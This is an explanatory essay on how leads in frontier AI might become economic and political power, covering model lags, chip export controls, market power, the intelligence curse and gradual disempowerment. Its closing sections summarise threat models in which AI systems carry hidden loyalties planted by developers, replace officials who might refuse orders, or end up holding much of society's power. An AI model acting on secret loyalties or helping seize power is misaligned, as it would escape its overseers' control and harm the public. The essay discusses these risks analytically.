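The lower figures may also be too low, because developers can train their models on the questions in public benchmarks, or on very similar ones, which raises their scores without improving the models as much at other work. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, compares results on nine public and eight private benchmarks. For each benchmark, it measures the time between the first closed model and the first open model to reach a given score. The lag was 4 to 6 months on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on the private ones.

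CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 follow the same pattern. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 per cent and Mythos Preview 92.9. On PortBench, a private test in which the model rewrites a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 per cent and Mythos Preview 80.1. The gap may be smaller on the science questions partly because they are too easy to separate the best models. But GLM-5.2 also did significantly worse on PortBench than Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

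Private benchmarks, by contrast, can overstate how far open models lag. Testers often run open models through outside providers to keep the questions secret, and the providers' faulty set-ups may lower the scores. The makers of closed models have also had access to some of these questions. A lag of four to eight months therefore seems a reasonable estimate for general ability in 2026, with longer lags on some demanding tasks.

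### Does a short lag matter more when progress is fast?

Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that a lead of even a few months could be enough for a decisive strategic advantage in a "soft takeoff", in which AI resembles the Industrial Revolution but moves 10 to 100 times faster. He thought that 30-year leads had been enough for a decisive advantage in the past, and at those speeds the equivalent lead would be between about four months and three years. He also thought that a leading project could preserve its lead partly by keeping its innovations secret.

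As in the earlier example of a follower six months behind on the same path, a fixed lag matters more the faster capability doubles. The general formula is

leader's capability ÷ follower's capability = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

A leader four months ahead is about 1.26 times (2^(4/12)) as capable as its follower if capability doubles every year, and 16 times (2^4) as capable if it doubles every month. In the second case, the follower might be unable to compete at all.

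The main reply is that copying may speed up too. If AI makes both research and copying twelve times faster, the four-month lag shrinks to about ten days, and the leader is again only 1.26 times as capable. If copying becomes only three times faster, the lag is 40 days and the leader is about 2.5 times as capable. Kokotajlo's argument does not hold if a takeoff makes technology leak ten or more times faster. He later improved the argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, and recommended against including the original in a review of the year's posts.

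AI should speed up some parts of copying more than others. It can help a follower read papers, rebuild software and work out how a rival's model behaves, but it would help less, at least at first, with obtaining chips or building data centres. A leader that expects fast copying can stop selling access to its best models, which would make distillation much harder.

The evidence so far is mixed. If other leading companies had sped up as much as METR found Anthropic had, and copying had kept pace, the lag should have fallen by nearly half. Instead, it rose from three months to four on Epoch's general index. That rise gives Kokotajlo's argument some support, but AISI found that the lag on cyber tasks fell over roughly the same period.

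### What have chip export controls done?

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips, partly to slow this kind of catching up. Before November 2026, exporters needed a licence to send such chips to about 40 countries, or to Chinese companies anywhere. Chinese companies could still use American chips by renting them in foreign data centres.

The US Commerce Department tightened the controls with an interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The law firm Holland & Knight, in *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), and Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) describe its main provisions:

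- Exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The same applies to companies from other restricted countries, and officials decide each application case by case.
- Exporters also need a licence for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for certain American-owned companies.
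- The rule formally ends the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences worldwide and controlled exports of the most advanced models' parameters. The government had never enforced it.

The limit for data centres is low, at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Ho expects leading American developers to have data centres with millions of chips soon. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence, so the measured lags don't yet reflect the rule's full effect.

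Evidence suggests that the earlier controls had some effect. 80,000 Hours reports that the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China. Ho expects the controls and China's difficulty making its own advanced chips to keep the capability gap from narrowing much over the next two or three years. He quotes Tang Jie of Zhipu, who said that the gap may be widening. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, partly because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

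Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence is more doubtful about the controls. According to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*, he found that the gap between the best Chinese and American models on the LiveBench benchmark had fallen from 15 per cent early in 2026 to 9 per cent in May and then 3 per cent. He argues that Chinese developers have learned to get more from the hardware available in China, which could weaken the effect of the controls. But LiveBench is only one benchmark, and a model can be close to the leaders on one test and far behind on another, as GLM-5.2 was.

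It is hard to say how large the lag would be without controls, because American companies also have more money for chips. 80,000 Hours estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic. Some of the difference in computing power would probably exist anyway. Chinese developers have also offset part of this disadvantage through distillation and smuggled or rented chips. The controls have probably made catching up more expensive but haven't stopped it.

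Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants democracies to keep their lead as large as possible so that they have room to slow AI development. When Zilan Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, none of them had a clear answer (*Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*).

### Having a technology and using it

A follower can have a model nearly as good as the leader's and still benefit much less from it. DeepSeek-R1 came out about four months after the first closed model with similar benchmark scores, but Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used it for economically valuable work. They think newer open models, such as Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3, can do many of the programming tasks that have made Anthropic's revenue grow fast.

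The lag in use can be longer than the lag on benchmarks for two reasons besides the time firms need to reorganise their work. Large closed developers have more business customers, whose feedback shows them where their models fail. A chip shortage can also limit use more than it limits benchmark scores, because a developer can concentrate its chips on training one excellent model and then have too few to run it for millions of customers.

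However, the followers' models were cheaper to use in AISI's comparisons. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2. In a similar comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. For work that an older model can already do well enough, many firms may prefer the cheaper model, so a follower's technology could spread further than the leader's.

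Economic history gives more reason to separate having a technology from using it. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri (2018) measured how long technologies took to reach different countries over the past two centuries and how intensively people then used them. The gap between rich and poor countries in arrival time had narrowed, while the gap in intensity of use had widened. In their model, these two changes account for about 80 per cent of the divergence in income between rich and poor countries since 1820.

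Suppose two countries get the same technology a year apart, and each firm that adopts it produces 10 per cent more. If adopting firms account for 80 per cent of output in one country and 20 per cent in the other, the first country gains 8 per cent and the second only 2 per cent. The difference remains long after the one-year delay has stopped mattering. But China already has large industries and many engineers, so the experience of the poorest countries may be an unreliable guide to its prospects.

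The political scientist Jeffrey Ding applies a similar idea to national power in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that countries rise mainly by spreading general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, through their whole economies, and less by leading in invention or in a few new industries. In the 1980s, Japan was strong in consumer electronics and semiconductors, and many people expected it to overtake the United States. It didn't, and Ding argues this was partly because computing spread more widely in the United States, helped by a larger supply of trained software engineers.

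If Ding is right, a country that leads in frontier AI could still lose ground to one that uses slightly older AI more widely. But his historical cases concern technologies that needed many trained people to put them to use. If AI can do much of that work itself, a country will be held back less by a shortage of engineers and more by a shortage of chips.

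## Who keeps the gains from a new technology?

A firm that uses AI well produces more, but it has to pay for the AI, the chips that run it and the electricity that powers them. Much of the gain may therefore go to its suppliers. It may also go to its customers, if competition forces the firm to lower its prices.

### Dividing a gain of 100

Suppose an AI system raises the value of a factory's yearly output by 100 and costs its seller 10 to run. The net gain is 90, and who gets it depends on who faces competition.

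| Situation | AI sellers | Factory | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only one company sells such AI | Nearly 90 | Almost nothing | Nothing |
| Several companies sell equally good AI | Almost nothing | Nearly 90 | Nothing |
| Several sell it, and factories need a scarce input | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | Nearly 90, to the input's owner |
| Several sell it, and many factories compete for customers | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | Nearly 90, to the customers |

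A single seller can charge nearly 100, because the factory is still slightly better off with the AI than without it. If several companies sell equally good AI, each can win the factory's business by undercutting the others, which pushes the price down to near the running cost of 10.

The scarce input in the third row is a complement, something the factory needs to benefit from the AI. It could be land, chips, energy or a licence. Suppose every factory needs extra electricity to use the AI, and the local grid has enough for only one factory in ten. The factories then bid up the price until they are paying nearly all of the 90 for electricity. The AI companies cannot take this money, because a factory can always switch to another AI company.

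Most real markets lie between these cases, because a leader's rivals usually sell something nearly as good. Suppose an older model raises the factory's output by 80 and costs 5. The factory would gain 75 from it, so the leader can charge at most 25 for AI that adds 100. A short lag between leader and follower therefore limits what the leader can keep, even if its AI is always the best. This limit does not apply to work that the older model cannot do at all.

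A seller without such rivals can charge its customers in several ways. Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, model a monopolist that charges firms an access fee for using its AI and a usage fee for each unit of work. It typically raises its fees to the point where any further increase would send firms back to hiring people. If a government caps one fee, the monopolist raises the other. For example, a factory that pays an access fee of 60 and almost 40 in usage fees gains nothing from a cap of 20 on the access fee, because the seller can then charge almost 80 for usage.

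Usage fees make each product more expensive, while access fees discourage new firms from entering the market. Athey and Scott Morton conclude that a country can be better off if it regulates both fees and helps displaced workers find productive jobs.

### How much have innovators kept in the past?

The economist William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators kept about 2.2 per cent of the value their innovations created. Schumpeterian profits are the profits above a normal return that a firm earns from a new product or a cheaper method.

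Company accounts don't list these profits separately, so Nordhaus inferred them from data on the US non-farm economy from 1948 to 2001. Profits should rise strongly with productivity if innovators keep most of the gains, but change little if competition passes the gains on through lower prices. The data fitted the second pattern much better. Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept about 7 per cent of the gains at first, and that this share shrank by about a fifth every year, which would leave it below 1 per cent after ten years.

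The estimate is an average for a whole economy, so it combines patented drugs with improvements that any competitor could copy within weeks. It relies on broad statistics and on Nordhaus's judgement of how quickly the profits fade. It counts only profits, so it doesn't treat high salaries at an innovating firm as gains that the innovator kept. The data end in 2001, before most of the growth of search engines, social networks and smartphones.

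Even a small share of the gains can be a lot of money. If AI created $10 trillion of value a year, 2.2 per cent of that would be $220 billion. If one or two companies received the whole $220 billion, they would be among the most profitable in history.

Research on "superstar firms", the most productive firms in an industry, suggests that income can become concentrated in a few firms. In *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (2020), David Autor and four co-authors used US census data from 1982 to 2012 to study labour's share, the part of income that goes to workers. They found that sales had become more concentrated in the largest firms of most industries, especially where technology was changing fast. Labour's share had fallen most in the industries where concentration had risen most.

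Most of this fall happened because sales moved to firms that already paid a small share of their income to workers. Suppose one firm pays workers 50 per cent of its income and another pays 70 per cent. If their incomes are equal, labour's share of the combined income is 60 per cent. If the first firm grows to earn four-fifths of the combined income, labour's share falls to 54 per cent, although neither firm has changed the share it pays workers.

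Nordhaus and Autor's group can both be right. If a firm dominates its market by charging less, customers get most of the gain even though the firm makes most of the sales. But the firm may be able to raise its prices once its competitors are gone.

### Where does the money from AI go?

Competition between AI developers became much stronger in 2024. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, report that OpenAI's GPT-4 was clearly ahead of every other model in September 2023. A little over a year later, 16 developers had surpassed the original GPT-4. Users comparing answers from the two top-ranked models without knowing which was which would have preferred the leader's only about 55 per cent of the time.

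Prices fell quickly. OpenAI cut the cost of producing a given amount of text by 92 per cent in less than 20 months while also improving its models. According to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, AI that matched GPT-3.5 on a common test of knowledge cost $20 per million tokens in November 2022 and $0.07 in October 2024. Korinek and Vipra cite observers who say the leading developers barely covered the cost of running their models. This is close to the second row of the table.

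By one estimate, Nvidia had 98 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics chips, which do most AI work, in early 2024. All the leading developers bought from it, although Google also made its own chips.

Financial results from autumn 2026 suggest that chips still bring in much more profit than models. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to 25 October, including $107.6 billion from data centres. Its net income was $65.3 billion, about 56% of revenue, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026).

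Anthropic published its accounts in October in an S-1, the document an American company files before it first sells shares to the public. According to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026), the company had revenue of $16.3 billion and a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026. Nvidia's profit in three months was about four times Anthropic's revenue for those six months.

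The huge loss is misleading, however, because $72.4 billion of it was an accounting charge that involved no cash, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. The charge arose because notes and similar contracts that investors can convert into shares became more valuable as Anthropic's valuation rose. The operating loss, which leaves out such charges, was $693 million, or about 4 per cent of revenue, down from 184 per cent a year earlier. Excluding some further costs, the company made an adjusted operating profit of $1.6 billion.

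Most of investors' gains from Anthropic so far therefore depend on profits they expect it to make later. Its current revenue goes largely to its suppliers. The Indian Express's *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that computing and infrastructure took 55 per cent of revenue in the first half of 2026, down from 201 per cent a year earlier. The drop could mean that Anthropic has gained some power over its prices, or that it has learned to serve more customers with each chip.

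Cloud companies buy chips and rent computing power to AI developers. Operators of very large data centres, a group that includes cloud companies, bought $60.1 billion of Nvidia's products in the latest quarter. A New York Times tally puts Anthropic's agreements for computing power, chips and data centres at up to $807 billion over the coming decade. The tally is an estimate, unlike the revenue and loss figures, and some of the agreements are conditional. If Anthropic paid the full amount evenly over ten years, the yearly cost would be about two and a half times its annualized revenue in early 2026.

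The cloud companies' gains thus depend partly on whether the developers keep growing. Alphabet and Amazon have also invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, so these three companies can earn money as owners even if competition lowers the price of computing.

Nvidia has powerful suppliers too. Its commitments to buy parts and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in six months, and it attributed the latest increase mainly to long-term purchases of memory chips. If memory becomes the scarcest input, memory makers may be able to take some of the profit Nvidia now earns.

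None of these accounts measures how much value AI has created. A customer who pays Anthropic $100 might gain $110 or $1,000 from it. Moggi (2026) makes a similar point in *The AI Regime* about revenue per employee, which is very high at leading AI companies. He argues that it reflects their pricing power and control of infrastructure and shouldn't count as evidence of higher output.

Consumer surplus is the difference between what a product is worth to its buyers and what they pay for it. In *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy* (2025), Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated it for generative AI by studying how much Americans would have to be paid to go without these tools for a month. The average user wanted $98, which comes to about $97 billion a year for all American users. The main sellers' US revenue from generative AI in 2024 was about $7 billion.

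On these figures, the sellers received about 7 per cent of the combined $104 billion, even before subtracting their costs. The answers are uncertain because few people have much experience of putting a price on a month without AI, and many used it for free. The estimate also leaves out most of the gains to businesses. The sellers' share may have changed a lot since then, because AI revenue has grown very quickly. Anthropic alone earned more than twice as much in six months of 2026 as all the main sellers earned in the United States in 2024.

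### Which firms gain from using AI?

Even if AI is cheap, the gains may go mainly to the large firms that adopt it first. Firooz, Leduc and Liu examine when this happens in *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?* (2026), a draft paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco. In their model, a firm must pay a fixed cost to start using AI, and a large firm can spread that cost over more sales.

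When AI becomes cheaper, large firms that already use it lower their costs and take sales from others, which makes the industry more concentrated. Some smaller firms also start using AI because it is now worth the fixed cost, and they win sales back. The first effect is stronger while few firms use AI, but once about 15 per cent have adopted it, the second becomes stronger and concentration falls. Firooz and colleagues put current US adoption at about 18 per cent, so they expect further adoption to make industries less concentrated.

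They also looked at listed American companies, using the share of job advertisements that asked for AI skills as a sign of adoption. The table compares industries where this share rose faster with industries where it rose more slowly. Each figure is the additional change associated with a one-standard-deviation larger rise in the share.

| Measure | 2010–2018 | 2019–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest firm's share of sales | +8.1 percentage points | +0.1 percentage points |
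| Markups, or prices relative to costs | About +5% | About +4% |

The link between AI and concentration had almost vanished by the later period, consistent with the model, but the link between AI and markups remained. Firooz and colleagues think the link with markups remained because better and cheaper AI lowers costs for the firms that use it, and these firms pass on only part of the saving. Customers can therefore miss some of the gains even when no single firm is taking over the industry.

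These are correlations across fewer than 90 industries, and job advertisements are an imperfect measure of AI adoption because they miss firms such as a small business that buys a chatbot subscription but hires no AI specialists. The predicted fall in concentration is also fragile, because 18 per cent is only slightly above the turning point. The model assumes that many companies produce AI and that new ones can enter, so it doesn't cover the case where a single company controls the supply.

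How workers fare may depend on which firms automate. *AI's impact depends on which firms adopt it*, a May 2025 London Business School article by one of its economics professors, summarises the professor's research on how unevenly automation spreads. Within a single US manufacturing industry, the firms that use robots most can use six times as many as those that use them least.

When the most advanced firms automate further, they increase their lead over competitors and make more profit, and labour's share of income falls. When lagging firms automate, wages and labour's share rise across the industry. This happens because the least productive firms set the industry's lowest wage, and other firms set their pay in relation to it. Suppose the lagging firms pay $20 an hour and more productive firms pay $25. If automation makes the lagging firms productive enough to pay $22, the other firms must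 also raise their pay to keep their staff.

This mechanism assumes that the lagging firms still need workers after they automate. It probably wouldn't hold if AI could do nearly all work, and the professor says that no prediction is reliable if AI approaches superintelligence. Athey and Scott Morton quote a later paper by Nordhaus (2021) on what happens as AI adds more and more capital to the economy: "Capital eventually gets virtually all the cake". In that model, the income workers get from their small remaining share still grows quickly because the economy does. Athey and Scott Morton doubt that workers would benefit from this growth if market power kept machine-made goods expensive.

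### What could turn competition into lasting market power?

Many digital markets began with fierce competition and ended with one or a few dominant companies. Korinek and Vipra describe how platforms lost money for years until most gave up and the survivors could charge much more. They consider whether the same could happen to AI developers.

The strongest similarity is in costs. Training a leading model is very expensive, while running it for one more customer is cheap, so a developer with more customers has lower average costs. Spending on computing for leading models has roughly tripled every year. If customers pay developers a total of 12 a year after running costs, and a leading model costs 3 to develop, the market can support four developers. If the cost of a model then triples each year while the market doubles, after two years a model costs 27 and the market yields 48, enough for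 one developer.

Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times as high as a year earlier, while its computing and infrastructure costs were about 4 times as high. Anthropic may have taken some of that revenue from competitors, so the whole market has probably grown more slowly. Still, its figures don't suggest that the market is becoming too small for several developers.

AI has weaker network effects than social media because a person gains little when someone else joins ChatGPT. Developers can learn from their users' data, but Korinek and Vipra don't think this is the main way models improve. If additional data quickly becomes less useful as a developer collects more, it may even help a lagging developer more than the leader.

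Customers' reliance on one developer may matter more, because a business that has built its work around that developer's AI may find it costly to switch. By September 2026, Anthropic's existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. This growth shows strong demand, but it gives Anthropic lasting power over prices only if those customers would find it hard to leave.

A developer could also pull away from its rivals through recursive self-improvement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing to mean that this is the core of Anthropic's business plan and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. If several developers succeed at about the same time, they may keep competing. If only one does, it could charge a monopoly price, or keep its best model for itself and compete with its own customers, as in the scenario where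 a single company outgrows the world.

Market power could also spread from one part of the industry to another. Google makes AI chips, runs a cloud business, develops the Gemini models and puts them into its email and office software. A company in this position could charge competing developers more for computing, or make its own AI the default in its products. Exclusive contracts can have similar effects. But such a company may also offer lower prices, because separate chip, cloud and AI companies would each add their own profit margin.

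Governments can make some of these outcomes less likely. Korinek and Vipra suggest common technical standards that make it easier to switch between models, rules against companies favouring their own products, and quick access for outsiders to the leading companies' best tools. They acknowledge that sharing data can conflict with privacy, and that publishing research or powerful models can conflict with safety.

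A good free open-weight model caps the leader's price without any regulation, just as the older model did in the factory example. This protection lasts only while companies keep publishing good models. Meta gave away its early Llama models partly because it made its money from advertising and was too far behind to sell AI successfully. A company that catches up may prefer to charge for its next model. If enough companies do, the free alternatives will slowly fall behind and the leader can raise its price.

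## How does an economic lead become political power?

A very rich actor doesn't automatically control others. Sytsma leaves open whether a decisive economic advantage leads to political or military dominance, because he thinks that depends on institutions, deterrence and strategic choices.

An actor with a large lead in AI might gain political power by threatening to cut others off from something they need. Automation might also make governments and companies less dependent on ordinary people, who would then have less influence over them. Or a small group might use AI, or the money from it, to steer or take over a government.

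### Cutting others off

In May 2018, the United States withdrew from the nuclear agreement with Iran and brought back sanctions. Many of the penalties applied to foreign firms, including some with no presence in the United States. European governments protested, but the sanctions had serious consequences because the United States is central to the world's financial network.

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, use this case to introduce a more general theory. Banks tend to join the payment and messaging systems that other banks already use, and each new member makes those systems more useful. Most traffic therefore ends up passing through a few hubs, such as SWIFT, the messaging service through which banks arrange international transfers. Private organisations build these hubs for efficiency, but a government with authority over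 a hub can use it in two ways:

- The "panopticon effect" is the ability to watch what passes through the hub. The name comes from Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a few people could observe everyone else.
- The "chokepoint effect" is the ability to cut others off from the hub, or to penalise them for using it.

A government needs legal or physical authority over the hub, and domestic laws and institutions that let it use that authority. The United States and its allies have both in financial messaging, so they can monitor banks and exclude them as long as the allies agree. On the internet, the United States can obtain information from the companies that run the hubs, but Farrell and Newman argue that it lacks the institutions to make them exclude whole countries.

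In their theory, states hold the power. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner 2020) defines the concept more broadly, so that any "actor" can exploit its position in a network, which would include an AI company. A company that runs its model on its own servers can see what its customers ask for and can stop serving them.

How much power this gives the company depends on the alternatives. Farrell and Newman note that their theory is unlikely to apply to goods that many suppliers sell and that need no shared network. A good open-weight model limits the political concessions a leader can demand, just as it limits the price the leader can charge. The threat of losing access would therefore be weak for most everyday work but much stronger for tasks that open-weight models cannot yet do.

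Hacking is one area where that difference matters. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not offer Mythos Preview to the general public. It gave the model to organisations it selected, many of them large American technology companies, so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their software before attackers had similar tools. Most other companies and governments did not get access. This showed that a private company can decide which institutions get to protect themselves first. It was not weaponized interdependence, because Anthropic gave safety as its reason and did not demand political concessions.

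A company's technical lead can give power to the government that regulates it, even when the company would rather sell to everyone. The November 2026 rule on rented chips, for example, gives American officials a say over which foreign data centres may serve Chinese companies, although it may reduce American chip makers' sales.

Chokepoints can also lose their value once others see the danger. Before the First World War, Britain had a near monopoly on the communications infrastructure of international trade and planned to use it against its enemies' economies. Germany responded to British control of undersea cables by trying to develop wireless technology. The political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye expect networks to have several hubs and to become less lopsided over time. Farrell and Newman are more doubtful, because a new hub is useful only if many users move to it together.

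That obstacle is smaller for AI models. A company can switch to another developer's model without waiting for its customers or competitors to do the same, although it may have to rebuild some of its software. Advanced chips are a stronger chokepoint because they have very few suppliers.

### Would AI revenue work like oil revenue?

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025) argue that governments and companies look after people because people bring in taxes and profits, and because they can threaten the position of those in charge by voting, striking or rebelling. A government that lives on income tax has a reason to build good schools, because educated workers earn more and pay more tax. If AI could do nearly all work better and more cheaply, the government would gain much less from educating people.

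Drago and Laine compare this to the "resource curse" in rentier states, which live mainly on income from a resource such as oil. In 2022, company taxes made up 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil provides about 30 per cent in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine suggest that the intelligence curse is taking hold when a rich country starts to depend on AI companies for revenue as oil states depend on oil.

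*What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross 2015) reviews the large body of research on oil's political effects and concludes that oil tends to make authoritarian governments last longer, increases some kinds of corruption and helps cause violent conflict in poorer countries. Since 1960, no country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico has successfully become a democracy. A meta-analysis of 29 studies found that oil had a negative effect on democracy.

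However, countries with and without oil differ in many other ways, so Haber and Menaldo (2008), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, looked at how each country changed as its own dependence on resources rose or fell. They found no link between dependence on oil or minerals and the undermining of democracy. Andersen and Ross later re-examined their analysis and argued that it does contain evidence of a negative effect on democracy. Ross accepts that the effects appear only under certain conditions, which researchers disagree about, and that the effect on authoritarian rule seems to have begun only after the 1970s.

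Ross's main finding is that oil helps existing autocracies survive. Even if he is right, a sudden source of income wouldn't necessarily turn an established democracy into an autocracy. Drago and Laine themselves cite a 2019 study which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with fairly strong democracies did not. Norway had been a stable democracy with an effective civil service for decades before it found oil. On this evidence, AI revenue seems more likely to entrench an existing autocracy than to end an established democracy.

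Oil states also vary widely in how they treat their citizens. Drago and Laine discuss research by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog on Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 deaths per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea was still 109 per 1,000 in 2010. Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by arguing that autocrats build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt.

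The history of oil states shows that people can have influence even when the government doesn't need their taxes. But Drago and Laine expect AI surveillance and cheap autonomous drones to make revolts much easier to prevent. Oil states also still depend on human soldiers, police and officials, so their history cannot show how a government would behave if it needed none of them.

### Who would pay the taxes?

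A government can get rich from oil while asking little of its citizens. Automation could instead leave it short of money at first. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models what happens when governments tax labour more heavily than capital and automation shifts income from workers to owners.

Suppose an economy produces 100, of which 60 goes to labour and 40 to capital. The government takes 30 per cent of labour income and 15 per cent of capital income, which gives it 24. If labour's share falls to 40, the government collects only 21. The economy would have to grow by about 14 per cent to restore the lost revenue, and the government would need more than 24 if the cost of public services rose with the size of the economy.

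To live on AI revenue, the government would therefore first have to tax it. This may be hard if the AI company is foreign. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), a foreign company charges local firms a licence fee for AI. The firms deduct the fee from their taxable profits and the company books the income abroad, so the host country's corporate tax collects almost nothing from the fee. A tax on the AI company's revenue works much better in the simulation. A tax on robots brings in some money, but it falls on the more competitive part of automation and misses the large profits from AI.

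A country without AI companies could thus lose its tax base without getting a new one. In a country that has them, the companies would have a lot of money at stake in tax law, and so a strong reason to try to influence it.

*Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing AI by the token, argues that governments should pass such taxes before they lose their incentive to look after their citizens. It also relies on the resource curse, but overstates the case by claiming that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with Oman's child mortality figures. The argument for acting early doesn't depend on that claim, because voters and workers have the most influence over a tax law while the government still needs their income and labour.

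Workers might not feel much urgency. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that labour's share of income in twelve industrialised economies is above the level that would maximise wages, so a technology that moderately reduced that share could raise wages. The result assumes competitive markets and is a poor guide to a world in which AI can do every job. But it means wages could rise for a time while governments came to depend less on workers.

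### Losing influence without anyone seizing it

Drago and Laine mainly worry that powerful people and organisations will stop needing everyone else. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar process in which even the people at the top may lose control.

"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that economies and governments serve human interests fairly well today partly because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting, and partly because they need people to function. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 per cent of national output, and roughly 60 per cent of output goes to workers as pay. States also depend on people for more than taxes. Soldiers and police can refuse orders, and judges and officials have discretion in applying the law. If AI systems took over these jobs, a government could ignore its citizens much more easily.

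Competition could push companies and countries to hand decisions to AI without anyone planning it. A company that requires human approval for every decision may lose business to a faster competitor that doesn't, and a country that keeps people in charge of its defence may fear falling behind one that relies on AI. As companies earn more from AI, they can also spend more on influencing laws, which may help them replace more people and earn more still.

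Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes that resemble the relative and absolute losses described earlier. In the milder one, people are richer than today but control a shrinking part of the economy and have little say in government. In the more extreme one, they struggle to afford basic necessities because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. In either case, much of the power may end up with AI systems, and the original leaders in AI might then not keep the gains from the process they started.

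Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account leaves out opposition. The feedback in the scenario always makes matters worse, while in real societies people also notice threats, form movements and demand new laws. They react to what they expect AI to do as well as to what it has already done. He therefore thinks serious social conflict could begin before AI can replace most workers, and he calls a sudden social break caused by the mere prospect of such AI a "social singularity".

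This is a good objection to the idea of a smooth and unnoticed decline, but a weaker reason to expect people to win. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and stop the process, and answer that AI could help governments predict unrest and shut it down before it has any effect. Both sides could be right about different periods. A general strike would be very powerful while AI does a tenth of the work and nearly useless once it does all of it. Neither paper offers data on how long the first period would last, and a fast change in AI would shorten it.

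### Control of the state

An actor that controlled a government would command its army, police and tax offices, so it would not need to outgrow its domestic rivals. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how AI could help a small group gain such control. Past coups have needed many people's cooperation, and some failed because soldiers or officials refused to take part. AI systems could do the work of those people and might not refuse.

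They are mainly concerned about three dangers:

- A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to that leader personally.
- Someone involved in building AI systems could give them secret loyalties, which might remain hidden after governments and armies had begun to use the systems.
- A few people could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than everyone else's at planning, persuasion or cyber operations.

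They recommend building AI systems that refuse to help with illegal seizures of power, having independent experts check for secret loyalties, and making sure several institutions have access to the most capable systems. The last proposal can conflict with limiting access for safety reasons. If fewer organisations have an AI that is very good at hacking, fewer can misuse it, but those that have it gain a larger advantage over everyone else. Giving courts, legislatures and outside evaluators access without releasing the system to the public would reduce this conflict.

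Heads of government pose these dangers at least as much as company executives do. A president already commands an army and can order it to adopt AI, whereas an executive would first have to overcome the existing army. The argument assumes that AI systems will be able to replace large numbers of soldiers and officials, and no coup of this kind has happened.

Companies and their owners can also seek influence legally. Leading the Future, a network of political action committees that favours light regulation of AI, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic said it would give $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports stronger safeguards for AI.

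These sums are large for a single policy issue but small for the companies. $20 million is a little more than five hours of Anthropic's average revenue in the first half of 2026. AI companies could therefore spend far more if they thought it would work. So far, some of the money has gone to opposing sides, which partly cancels out its effect. The spending also shows that the companies still need elected politicians' approval, and a donation doesn't guarantee that the candidate will win or vote as the donor hoped.

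### What limits a leading company or government?

A dispute in early 2026 showed how vulnerable a leading AI company can be to government pressure. Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department then declared the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with military contractors. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California blocked the government's action while the case continued.

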